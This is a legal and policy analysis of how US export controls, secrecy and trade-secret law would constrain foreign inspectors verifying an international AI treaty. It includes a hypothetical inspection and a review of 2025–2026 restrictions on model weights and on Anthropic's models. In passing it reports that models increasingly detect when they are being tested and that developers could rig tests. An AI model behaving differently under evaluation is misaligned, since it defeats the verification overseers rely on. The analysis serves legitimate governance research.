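# Export controls, secrecy laws and trade secrets as legal barriers to foreign inspection of AI

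## What a foreign inspector would need to see, and which laws apply

Export controls, secrecy laws and trade secret law govern what companies and governments show to foreigners. They matter for artificial intelligence because researchers have proposed agreements under which states would limit or supervise AI development, and states that distrust each other would want to verify compliance. Foreign inspectors, meaning inspectors who are not nationals of the state they inspect, would do much of this verification. They would ask for things that AI companies guard closely. In the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, the law may forbid a company to show some of those things to a foreigner even if the company is willing.

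In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that states negotiating over nuclear inspections pressed to protect state and commercial secrets and to avoid passing new legislation. He is fairly optimistic that preparation could reduce the legal barriers to an AI treaty to a level that nuclear negotiators were able to handle. But the barriers he has in mind are mostly missing precedents and missing authorities, which are easier to overcome than a statute that makes the inspection itself an offence.

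### What inspectors would ask for

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language digest from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, lists three things a verifier should know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the AI systems trained on them can do. To find these out, a verifier needs five kinds of material.

The simplest thing an inspector would need to see is an inventory of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under their draft, each state registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state lists the chips'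 location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and updates the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors then count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that counting chips and installing cameras could begin immediately, given access to the buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive.

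Power records provide a cross-check because analysts can use them to estimate how much computation a data centre performed. Wasil, Reed and colleagues caution in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the estimate is coarse and may catch only large violations. Still, inspectors with an accurate chip inventory can calculate the most training those chips could do in a given time. On the treaty drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which their draft bans training runs outright.

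An inventory doesn't show what the chips were doing. To find out, inspectors need training code (the programs that build a model) and logs (records of what ran, when and on which machines). The draft treaty requires a state to report any training run above 10²² operations before it starts, and to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. With logs, a verifier can also rerun part of a declared job and see whether the result matches.

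*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that code also matters because a better algorithm yields a more capable model from the same chips, and finding one may take very little hardware. It cites an estimate that developers could have reached about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss that kind of progress.

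An inspector would also need some access to the model weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the software that runs them, make up an AI model. Without it, the inspector cannot be sure that the model under test is the one the company trained or sells. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that very different rules, from compulsory safety tests to limits on military models, pose much the same problem, because the verifier has to identify which models, data and code a developer used and then run tests on them. Under the draft treaty, a state gives the treaty's technical body, on request, the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

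Training data would show whether a developer kept to rules on content, such as a cap on machine-written text, but Scher notes that methods for proving that a particular data set produced a particular model need more research. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say inspectors might also come across other people's secrets in the data, including personal and health information, classified material, trade secrets, and banking records covered by secrecy laws.

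Finally, an inspector would need to see test results, which indicate what a model can do. An unexplained jump in ability suggests that someone has used undeclared chips or forbidden research. Scher treats such a jump only as grounds for further investigation, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The inspecting side may also need to keep some tests secret from the laboratory. As Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*, a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information.

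The proposals agree on the main items, but they are less independent than their number suggests, because Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote several of them and other names recur. The longest list of demands comes from a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and a treaty that only capped chip numbers could require only the inventory. Inspecting declared laboratories also does not by itself reveal secret data centres, and Scher considers finding them the hardest problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules on data centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

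### Ways of showing, and who is looking

A laboratory can show a model or a file in three ways, and the law may treat them differently.

**Inspection on the premises** means that visitors examine the material where it is kept and take nothing away. The draft treaty takes this approach for code and data. It provides for supervised access, a log of who opened what, and safeguards against copying, and it bans inspectors from removing storage devices or data. It also allows review through approved secure mechanisms. The weakness of this approach is that inspectors can remember what they read. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. An engineer who spends an afternoon reading a training script may remember the part that matters.

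**Handing over a copy** gives the inspectors the most freedom and the laboratory the least protection. The draft treaty's rule on checkpoints requires a state to supply the weights to an international body that asks for them, even though inspectors may not carry data out of the building.

**Remote queries** let an outsider question a model and read its answers without seeing its inner workings. According to Harack, developers generally give outside evaluators only this kind of access at present. Baker and colleagues explain why it is not enough for a treaty. Inspectors cannot learn about the systems a developer runs in private by querying its public products, a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and rig the answers, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how the developer trained the model.

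Engineers are working on a variant of the first method in which a program reads the secret material and the inspectors see only its result. Harack describes a demonstration by OpenMined (a non-profit), the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on data that each kept private. People can check a program line by line for what it will remember or transmit, which they cannot do with a human inspector. Harack thinks the current technology is good enough for commercial models but would not trust it to protect state secrets from a determined great power.

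Managed access is a low-tech way to limit what inspectors see. The host may shroud, remove or restrict the view of sensitive items if it offers other evidence of compliance. Under a similar provision in the draft treaty, foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sites that matter for national security and rely more on automated checks. Where no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Switching chips off works well for hardware. Code is harder to deal with, because the lines a company most wants to cover are often the ones that would prove or disprove a violation.

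Inspectors also differ in who employs them. A foreign official works for another government, perhaps a rival one. In one modest example, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to the blogger tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Staff of an international body owe their duty to the organisation, although under the draft treaty that organisation would pass information about declared training runs to Washington and Beijing. A private evaluator with foreign staff gains access through a contract with the laboratory. The employer can affect how politically acceptable a visit is, and a treaty could give its staff special legal status, but joining an international body does not change an inspector's nationality.

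### One inspection in two countries

Suppose that the United States and China have signed an agreement that provides for inspections, and that neither has yet changed its domestic law. A six-person team arrives at a US laboratory, a private company that sells its models to the public and does some work for the government. The members are:

- a British citizen
- a Brazilian citizen
- a Chinese citizen
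- a Russian citizen
- an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States
- a Canadian citizen born in Iran

The six people work for an international body that the agreement created. If they were instead officials on loan from their governments or employees of a private evaluator, the legal answer might be different in each case.

The mix of nationalities is deliberate. Britain is a close US ally within NATO, Brazil is a US partner outside NATO, and China and Russia are the countries the US government most wants to keep from acquiring advanced technology. The Indian member holds a foreign passport but does not necessarily count as a foreigner under every statute. The Canadian member raises the question of whether birthplace matters as well as citizenship.

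The team makes five requests. It wants to see the chip inventory and a year of power records, and to check them by walking through the data centre. It wants to read the training code and logs for the company's newest model. It wants a copy of that model's weights or, failing that, permission to test them inside the building. It wants to search and sample the training data. Last, it asks for the results of the company's safety tests, including the questions and the model's answers. Meanwhile, a matching team that includes Americans makes the same requests at a private laboratory in China.

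### Which laws could apply

Four bodies of law apply, one of which is export control. The main US export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and technical data. Under the EAR's deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, even if the person takes nothing home. China also has export controls.

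US secrecy law includes the classification system and a category called Restricted Data, which covers information on nuclear weapon design and nuclear material. The law treats this information as secret from its creation, whoever produces it. Chinese secrecy law protects state secrets, which are matters that relate to national security and national interests and that only a limited group may know for a set time.

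Data-transfer rules restrict sending certain data abroad or giving certain foreigners access to it. China's rules cover "important data", whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public interests. Trade secret law protects valuable business information that its owner takes care to keep confidential.

| Item | Export control | Classification and state secrets | Data-transfer rules | Trade secret law |
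|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and power records | Could apply to technical detail about the chips, hardly to a bare count | Could apply if the site serves the military or another secret purpose | Could apply in China, as important data | Could apply |
| Training code and logs | Could apply | Could apply to secret government work | Could apply to logs that contain users' data | Could apply |
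| Model weights | Could apply | Could apply to models built for secret work or on secret data | Could apply if the weights reveal personal or important data | Could apply |
| Training data | Could apply if the data include controlled technical information | Could apply if the data include secrets | Could apply | Could apply, including to suppliers' secrets |
| Test results | Could apply if questions or answers contain controlled technology | Could apply, for instance to nuclear weapons questions | Could apply in China, as important data | Could apply |

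Trade secret law, in the last column, has an entry in every row, but it differs from the other barriers because a company may disclose its own secrets. Suppose the head of the US laboratory wants to help. If export law requires a licence before the Russian member may read the training code, showing him the file without one is a violation and possibly a crime, however willing she is. If only trade secret law applies, she can have all six visitors sign a confidentiality agreement and open the file. She cannot waive protection for another company's secrets, though, and a chip maker or data supplier may have given the laboratory information under a contract that forbids her to pass it on.

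Trade secret law does not require her to turn the team away, but she may do so if she would rather not help, unless another law obliges her to admit them. The agreement itself does not oblige her, because it binds the United States and her company never signed it.

A government that wanted the visit to go ahead would have two separate tasks. Where the law forbids the laboratory to show inspectors something, the government has to grant a licence or create a carve-out, an exemption that makes the inspection lawful. Where the law merely lets the laboratory refuse, the government has to require it to admit inspectors or give it a good enough reason to agree. The laboratory could still refuse if it had only a carve-out, and a duty to admit inspectors without a carve-out could force it to break one law to obey another.

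## How showing technology to a foreigner becomes an export under US law

Before the head of the US laboratory opens her training code to six visitors, she has to consult the EAR. The main definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, in its text of 17 August 2026. The bureau, usually called BIS, is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the EAR. She has to answer these questions in order:

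1. Do the regulations cover the item at all?
2. Is it technology or source code, or something else?
3. Would the visit "release" it?
4. Is the visitor a foreign person, and of which country?
5. Does the item's classification require a licence for that country?
6. Does an exclusion or a standing permission apply?

Ordinary training code usually passes this test without a licence. Advanced chip technology often doesn't.

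### What the regulations cover

Under section 734.3, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. Not all of these items need a licence. Whether one does depends mostly on the Commerce Control List, which gives each restricted item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that determines which controls apply. Everything else subject to the EAR is labelled EAR99, and most EAR99 items can go to most places without a licence.

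Unlisted items of US origin are still subject to controls on particular users and uses, as Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls*. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties that may receive US items only with special permission, so an inspector on loan from an organisation on that list could need a licence even for EAR99 code.

Some information is not subject to the EAR. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it with no restriction on passing it further, for instance from a library or an open website. All six visitors may therefore read a published paper or download an open model. The EAR also exclude patents and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A laboratory's private code doesn't qualify. Under a note to section 734.8, research results become subject to the EAR once a company decides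 to keep them proprietary. The company could remove its code from the EAR's scope by publishing it, but that would also release any methods in the code that the agreement is meant to keep from spreading.

A less familiar exclusion, for work on technical standards, would do little to help inspectors. Section 734.10 takes certain technology and software outside the EAR when someone releases it for a "standards-related activity", which includes checking whether a product conforms to a standard. If the rules being checked were written as a published technical standard, a lawyer might argue that the inspection qualified. But apart from some encryption and spacecraft items, the exclusion covers only EAR99 items and items listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, and few of the visitors would need a licence for those anyway.

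### Technology, source code and release

The deemed-export rule, in section 734.13 of the Export Administration Regulations, covers only "technology" and source code. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, make, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. Source code is a program as programmers write it. The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, so a laboratory can let a foreign visitor run a compiled program on its own computers. Sending the same program abroad would be an ordinary export.

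Under these definitions, items in the team's requests that look alike in a data centre fall into different categories. Chip counts, locations and serial numbers are not information for making or running a chip, and neither are a year's electricity readings. Training code is source code. Logs can contain some technology, because the settings of a training run would help another developer build a similar model. Chip documentation varies. A sales brochure is published, but a manual given only to customers under a confidentiality agreement is not. A design file is plainly technology, because it describes the circuits in enough detail to manufacture them.

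Under section 734.15, a release can happen through conversation, documents, or "visual or other inspection" that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, so reading source code on a screen is a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) listed visual inspection of US-origin equipment among the forms of release. The current wording makes it clearer that the inspection must reveal technology or source code. A visitor who walks past closed server cabinets learns only roughly how many there are. If a technician opens one and explains how the cooling works, that may be a release, though the technology is probably EAR99.

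This definition favours the method in which a program reads the secret files and inspectors see only its result. Inspectors who see only that the code matches the declared version have seen neither technology nor source code. The laboratory must still keep passwords and decryption keys away from them. Under section 734.19, a person who hands over a key knowing that an unauthorised release would follow needs the same permission as for handing over the material itself.

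Section 734.17 defines export separately for encryption software. A transfer of encryption source code inside the United States counts as an export only if it goes to an embassy or an affiliate of a foreign country. Most large codebases contain some encryption routines. These should cause no difficulty when the inspectors are staff of an international body, but sharing them with officials on loan from a foreign ministry would be riskier.

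### Using a model from a distance

Remote queries are different because the inspector uses software that stays on the laboratory's machines. BIS's older advice on cloud computing held that a company that provides computing capacity is not sending the user any "commodity, software, or technology", as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes it. By the same reasoning, an inspector who types questions into a model and reads the answers has not received the model. But if a safety test draws out controlled technology, such as a method for making a restricted item, showing the answer to a foreign person releases that technology.

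BIS departed from this advice for one purpose in November 2026, with an interim rule on remote access. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 H100s. An international inspectorate querying a model inside an American laboratory would be a very different case. WilmerHale notes that BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear, because a bill to give it authority over remote access, which BIS had supported, did not become law. Still, a laboratory's lawyer can no longer assume that BIS will never regulate remote use.

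### Which foreigner, and from where

Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected individual, such as a refugee or a person with asylum. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces an older version of the deemed-export rule, which has the same exemptions for permanent residents and protected individuals. The Indian member of the team is a permanent resident, so showing her the code is legally the same as showing it to an American.

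The EAR also count foreign governments and international organisations as foreign persons, including the organisation that employs the inspector. She may read the code, but she may not share it with her employer or her Chinese colleague as if they were domestic recipients. A confidentiality agreement would have to require her to keep the code from her own employer, which is an unusual position for an inspector.

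For everyone else, section 734.13 uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Birthplace doesn't matter, so a Canadian born in Iran is treated as Canadian if Canada is her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain would count as British, but one who had only worked in London on a visa would still count as Chinese. The older text referred to a person's "home country or countries", which left more doubt about people with two passports.

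### Which items need a licence

Cremean finds that US controls on AI have focused on hardware, and that the few software controls are narrow and aimed at niche closed models. One of them, from January 2020, covered software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. BIS never listed general training code for language models, so the laboratory's code is probably EAR99, unless it contains anything in another category. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091, which had covered the weights of the most advanced models.

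The list matters most for chip technology. Several ECCNs cover technology for the "development" or "production" of restricted chips, so a design file for an advanced processor is covered for the same reason as the processor. Some low-level source code can be covered too. Many laboratories write programs that closely control a chip's circuits, and some design their own chips. Code that merely runs fast on a chip does not help anyone build the chip, but comments in low-level code sometimes contain information that a chip maker disclosed in confidence, and software written to design or test a restricted chip may have its own ECCN.

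In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to restrict AI chips as a class. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the revision required a licence to send chips in ECCN 3A090, and the associated software and technology, to more than 40 countries. Officials were to presume denial for China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, and approval for most of the rest.

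BIS exempted deemed exports from these licence requirements in section 742.6 of the EAR, probably because American chip companies employ many engineers from the countries concerned. Under this rule, a company that needed a licence to email a file to Shanghai could discuss the same file with a Chinese engineer in California without one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS invited comments on whether to apply the controls to deemed exports. BIS tightened the chip rules again in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), but left the exemption in place.

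The exemption removes only the licence requirement that the chip rules created. Older national-security controls still apply to deemed exports, and they cover a good deal of processor technology. ECCN 3E002, for instance, covers technology for processor cores that carry out many calculations at once, which AI chips are built to do. A design document can fall under both sets of controls, in which case showing it to a foreigner can still require a licence under the older ones.

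In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced what it called "a limited number of deemed export requirements" for quantum computing, aerospace technology and integrated circuits. The integrated circuit requirements concerned gate-all-around transistors, a newer design used in the most advanced chips. A general licence, which companies can use without applying, let them keep sharing this transistor technology with foreign staff they already employed when the rule took effect. It also let them release the quantum technology to nationals of countries such as China if they reported the releases each year. The transistor provision would not cover a visiting inspector, who is not an existing employee.

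The November 2026 rule does not seem to have changed any of this, as none of the significant changes Holland & Knight list concerns deemed exports. But the rule extended the licence requirement in section 742.6 to Brazil and four Asian countries, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that the extension covers related software and technology. The Brazilian inspector therefore needs a licence under the chip rules to see the chip documents in the United States, unless the old exemption also governs the new paragraph, as its place in the same section suggests. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the rule includes a mechanism for adding countries.

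A licence exception, which is a standing permission to export under certain conditions, can also remove the need to apply for a licence. Exception TSR covers some national-security technology for friendly countries if the recipient gives a written assurance not to pass it on. The British and Brazilian inspectors could probably use it for technology under ECCN 3E002. Exception TSU, as reproduced in Casemine's *Technology and software* (2016), covers such things as operating instructions, sales information, bug fixes and mass-market software. Inspection is not one of its purposes. Another exception covers certain international inspectors, but BIS did not write it for AI.

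### What the inspectors take home

The exemption for deemed exports suits an engineer who lives in California. An inspector goes home, and has to report to someone.

Taking technology out of the United States "in any manner" is an ordinary export under section 734.13. A Chinese inspector who lawfully read a design document for a 3A090 chip in the laboratory would need a licence to carry her notes to Beijing, or to describe the design to colleagues by telephone after she got home. The treaty proposals raise the concern that inspectors will remember what they read, and export law places a continuing legal duty on each inspector not to export that knowledge without a licence.

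If the international body had its headquarters in Vienna, for example, releasing US technology there to a person from a third country would be a "deemed reexport" to that person's country under section 734.14. A change of user within Austria would be a "transfer" under section 734.16, which can need separate permission. Section 734.20 relaxes these rules somewhat for organisations that are authorised to hold the technology. They may share it with a colleague if the United States would have allowed it to go to the colleague's country anyway. They may also share it with certain long-term employees, but for most nationalities this comes with conditions such as a security clearance or screening for contacts with countries under a US arms embargo. Such contacts include regular travel to one of these countries or a salary from its government. BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts is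 a risk, so a Chinese official on loan to the inspectorate would almost certainly fail the screening.

Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to a set standard, nobody else gets the means to decrypt it, and the sender does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The laboratory could therefore deposit an encrypted copy of its code and logs in Vienna and keep the key. If a dispute arose, the inspectors could check that the copy was the one deposited and negotiate over who may open it. The same deposit in Beijing would not qualify, because China is under a US arms embargo. A US-China treaty that gave each side a sealed copy of the other's files would need either storage in a third country or a change in the rule.

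### When the laboratory does military work

The ITAR apply only if the laboratory has technical data about defence articles, for example from adapting a model to guide a weapon. Their definition of release, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56*, is close to the EAR's and also includes visual inspection.

The ITAR treats nationality differently. Under section 120.50, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Being born in Iran doesn't by itself make the Canadian inspector an Iranian citizen. But if she ever was one, showing her the data is an export to Iran as well as to Canada, even though her Canadian passport solves the problem under the other set of rules. US policy is to refuse exports of defence technology to Iran.

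The ITAR are also stricter by default, because even close allies need authorisation unless an exemption applies, and China and Russia face a policy of denial. A laboratory that does both military and other work would sensibly keep the military data on separate systems and not show it to visitors, but an inspector would then want some evidence that those systems contain only what the laboratory claims.

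### Penalties and waiting times

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, a wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent, which in 2025 was capped at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. It can also bar a company from exporting, which may be the worst of the three penalties for a business with customers and data centres abroad. ITAR violations carry the same maximum prison term and criminal fine, and the maximum civil penalty was about $1.27 million in 2025.

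The laboratory can apply for a licence instead. BIS must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. In the early 2020s the average was about five or six weeks, but that covers all sorts of goods, and an application to show chip designs to a Russian official would not be typical. Even a 90-day wait would be awkward for inspectors, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to update their chip registers at least that often. A team could still be waiting for permission to check one declaration when the next arrived.

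### The six inspectors

The table applies when the team reads the material inside the United States, no member comes from a listed organisation, and the laboratory has found no controlled technology in its training code.

| Inspector | Ordinary training code | Documents covered only by the 3A090 chip rules | Processor-core technology under ECCN 3E002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British citizen | No licence | No licence | Licence, or probably exception TSR |
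| Brazilian citizen | No licence | Probably no licence, depending on the November 2026 text | Licence, or probably exception TSR |
| Chinese citizen | No licence | No licence to read, but a licence to take home | Licence |
| Russian citizen | No licence | No licence to read, but a licence to take home | Licence |
| Indian citizen, US permanent resident | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person |
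| Canadian citizen born in Iran | No licence | No licence | No licence |

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS required licences for a very wide range of exports to Russia, but it left deemed exports out of those new requirements, which explains the Russian entry for training code. The older controls on Russian nationals stayed in force.

### Does the law forbid inspection?

Deemed-export law allows all six inspectors to read ordinary training code on the premises and to see chip counts and power records. A Chinese or Russian inspector would need a licence to see processor designs or the newest transistor technology, and BIS would probably refuse it. She may read some other technology but not take it home, which is nearly as restrictive as a ban for an inspector who has to write a report.

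How much the chip restrictions matter depends on what inspectors must do under the agreement. They can count processors without seeing a circuit design. But if the agreement relied on monitoring features built into the chips, Chinese inspectors would want to check the design for back doors before trusting any readings. That would be their most reasonable request, and current law obstructs it more than any other.

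A licence requirement is also weaker than a ban. The same government signed the agreement and grants the licences, and its officials can change a policy such as a presumption of denial. For a willing administration, the deemed-export rules in the EAR therefore seem to be mostly an administrative problem. They are harder for the laboratory, which has to classify its own material and bears the penalty if it gets the answer wrong. A codebase written by hundreds of engineers will not already be sorted by ECCN. BIS offers classifications and advisory opinions on request, but under section 734.3 nobody may rely on these as a ruling that an item is subject to the EAR. A cautious lawyer would apply for a licence that the law may not require, or tell the visitors to wait.

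The freedom to show training code also depends on its absence from the control list, which BIS can change quickly. BIS introduced the September 2024 controls through an interim rule, without first consulting on a draft. It can also tell a single company that it needs a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic. If BIS listed training code next month, the Chinese and Russian inspectors could lose access to it even if the agreement stayed the same.

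## US export controls on model weights and model access, 2025–2026

The US government has restricted AI models themselves twice, first through a rule and then through a letter. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of the most powerful models to its control list, but it stopped enforcing the rule within months and deleted the entry in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and by the end of that day no customer anywhere could use the company's two newest models.

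### The listed control on weights

BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. Most of the rule dealt with where companies could build large clusters of AI chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, for model weights. According to a summary on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, the entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of that threshold. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria in January 2025, though it expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

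The entry had three exclusions:

- published weights, which the public can obtain freely
- a closed model built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher
- any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model

Because of the last exclusion, the threshold could rise without any action by BIS. If a company had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer have been controlled. The entry also did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or the surrounding code.

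A laboratory needed a licence to export covered weights to any country. BIS kept a list of close allies, including Britain and Canada, and presumed that it would refuse applications for everywhere else. Licence Exception AIA let a laboratory send weights to companies based in the listed countries without applying. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also let those companies hold the weights in some unlisted countries if the storage facility met certain security guidelines. An international inspectorate would have fitted this scheme badly, because it has no parent company in a listed country and because BIS would have presumed refusal for a copy sent to an office in Vienna, as Austria was not on the list.

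BIS classed the weights as technology under 4E091, so giving them to a foreigner inside the United States was a deemed export. Mondaq describes one exemption, for "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the listed countries, but none of the six inspectors is such an employee. The British and Canadian members would have needed a licence, which BIS might well have granted. The Brazilian, Chinese and Russian members would have faced a presumption of denial. The Indian member, as a permanent resident, would not have needed a licence. All six could probably still have tested the model in the building, as long as they saw its answers and not the weights.

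The rule also covered weights trained outside the United States if the developer used chips controlled under the EAR, whatever the export destination. In principle, a Chinese laboratory that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips needed a US licence before it could send the weights to an inspectorate in a third country. China would have been very unlikely to accept that requirement in an agreement between equals.

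In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule and its licence requirement stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and during that time an exporter who ignored the requirement was protected only by BIS's announcement.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's list of changes includes the deletion of the ECCN itself, the special provision for weights trained abroad, and Licence Exception AIA. Advanced chips and their associated software and technology remain controlled, but nothing on the firm's list replaces the control on weights.

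### The letter to Anthropic

By then the Commerce Department had restricted two models without using the control list. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of approved organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

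BIS can send an is-informed letter without publishing it or consulting anyone first. Its earlier letters were mostly about hardware. In August 2022, for instance, it told Nvidia to obtain licences before sending its best AI chips to China or Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in an article on Mondaq that extending export controls to AI models and to providing access to them was unprecedented.

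Officials worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness it had been shown was minor and that other public models could produce the same results. A senior administration official also blamed the way the company had responded to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

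The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This covered the company's own foreign staff in the United States. Although the letter only required a licence, Anthropic could not apply on behalf of hundreds of millions of users, and it treated the letter as an order to suspend foreign access. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

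The Indian inspector's lawful access would have depended on the letter's exact wording. Mayer Brown describes the requirement as covering any "foreign person", a term that excludes permanent residents under the EAR. Anthropic wrote "foreign national", which ordinarily includes them. If the letter used "foreign person", she could lawfully have kept using the models.

### The two legal grounds

As its first ground, the Commerce Department cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets it set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This provision is hard to apply to a language model because the statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A circuit design is information for making a chip, but it is less obvious what a language model is information for making.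 Mayer Brown points out in its article that the letter did not identify such an item. The firm adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

A government lawyer could respond that the EAR already control some technology for developing intrusion software, and that a model able to write working attack code supplies that technology. This argument is reasonable for particular outputs but weaker for controlling the whole model, which most people use for other things.

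The department's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence by letter where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis. But the provision is limited to named countries, and the letter applied equally to Canadians and Britons. The firm knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

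The risk of diversion might justify strict checks on foreign customers, since a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Toronto. But it doesn't explain very well why Anthropic's foreign engineers in the United States had to lose access too.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations it could now supply as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, although that version had stronger safeguards. On the same day another developer announced that it would first release its new models only to a small group whose membership it had shared with officials, a restriction the government had requested rather than ordered.

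The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The commitments listed in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) include giving designated government partners early access to test new models and their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to Mythos 5 among its American and foreign partners. The government therefore apparently kept a say in who received Mythos 5 even after the licence requirement ended.

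Legion LegalTech, a customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, had meanwhile sued in the federal court in Washington after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. The suit, filed on 23 June, asked the judge to set the directive aside, as CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports. Anthropic was not a party. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he feared the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

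Legion argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a challenger's best argument is that officials acted outside the Act altogether.

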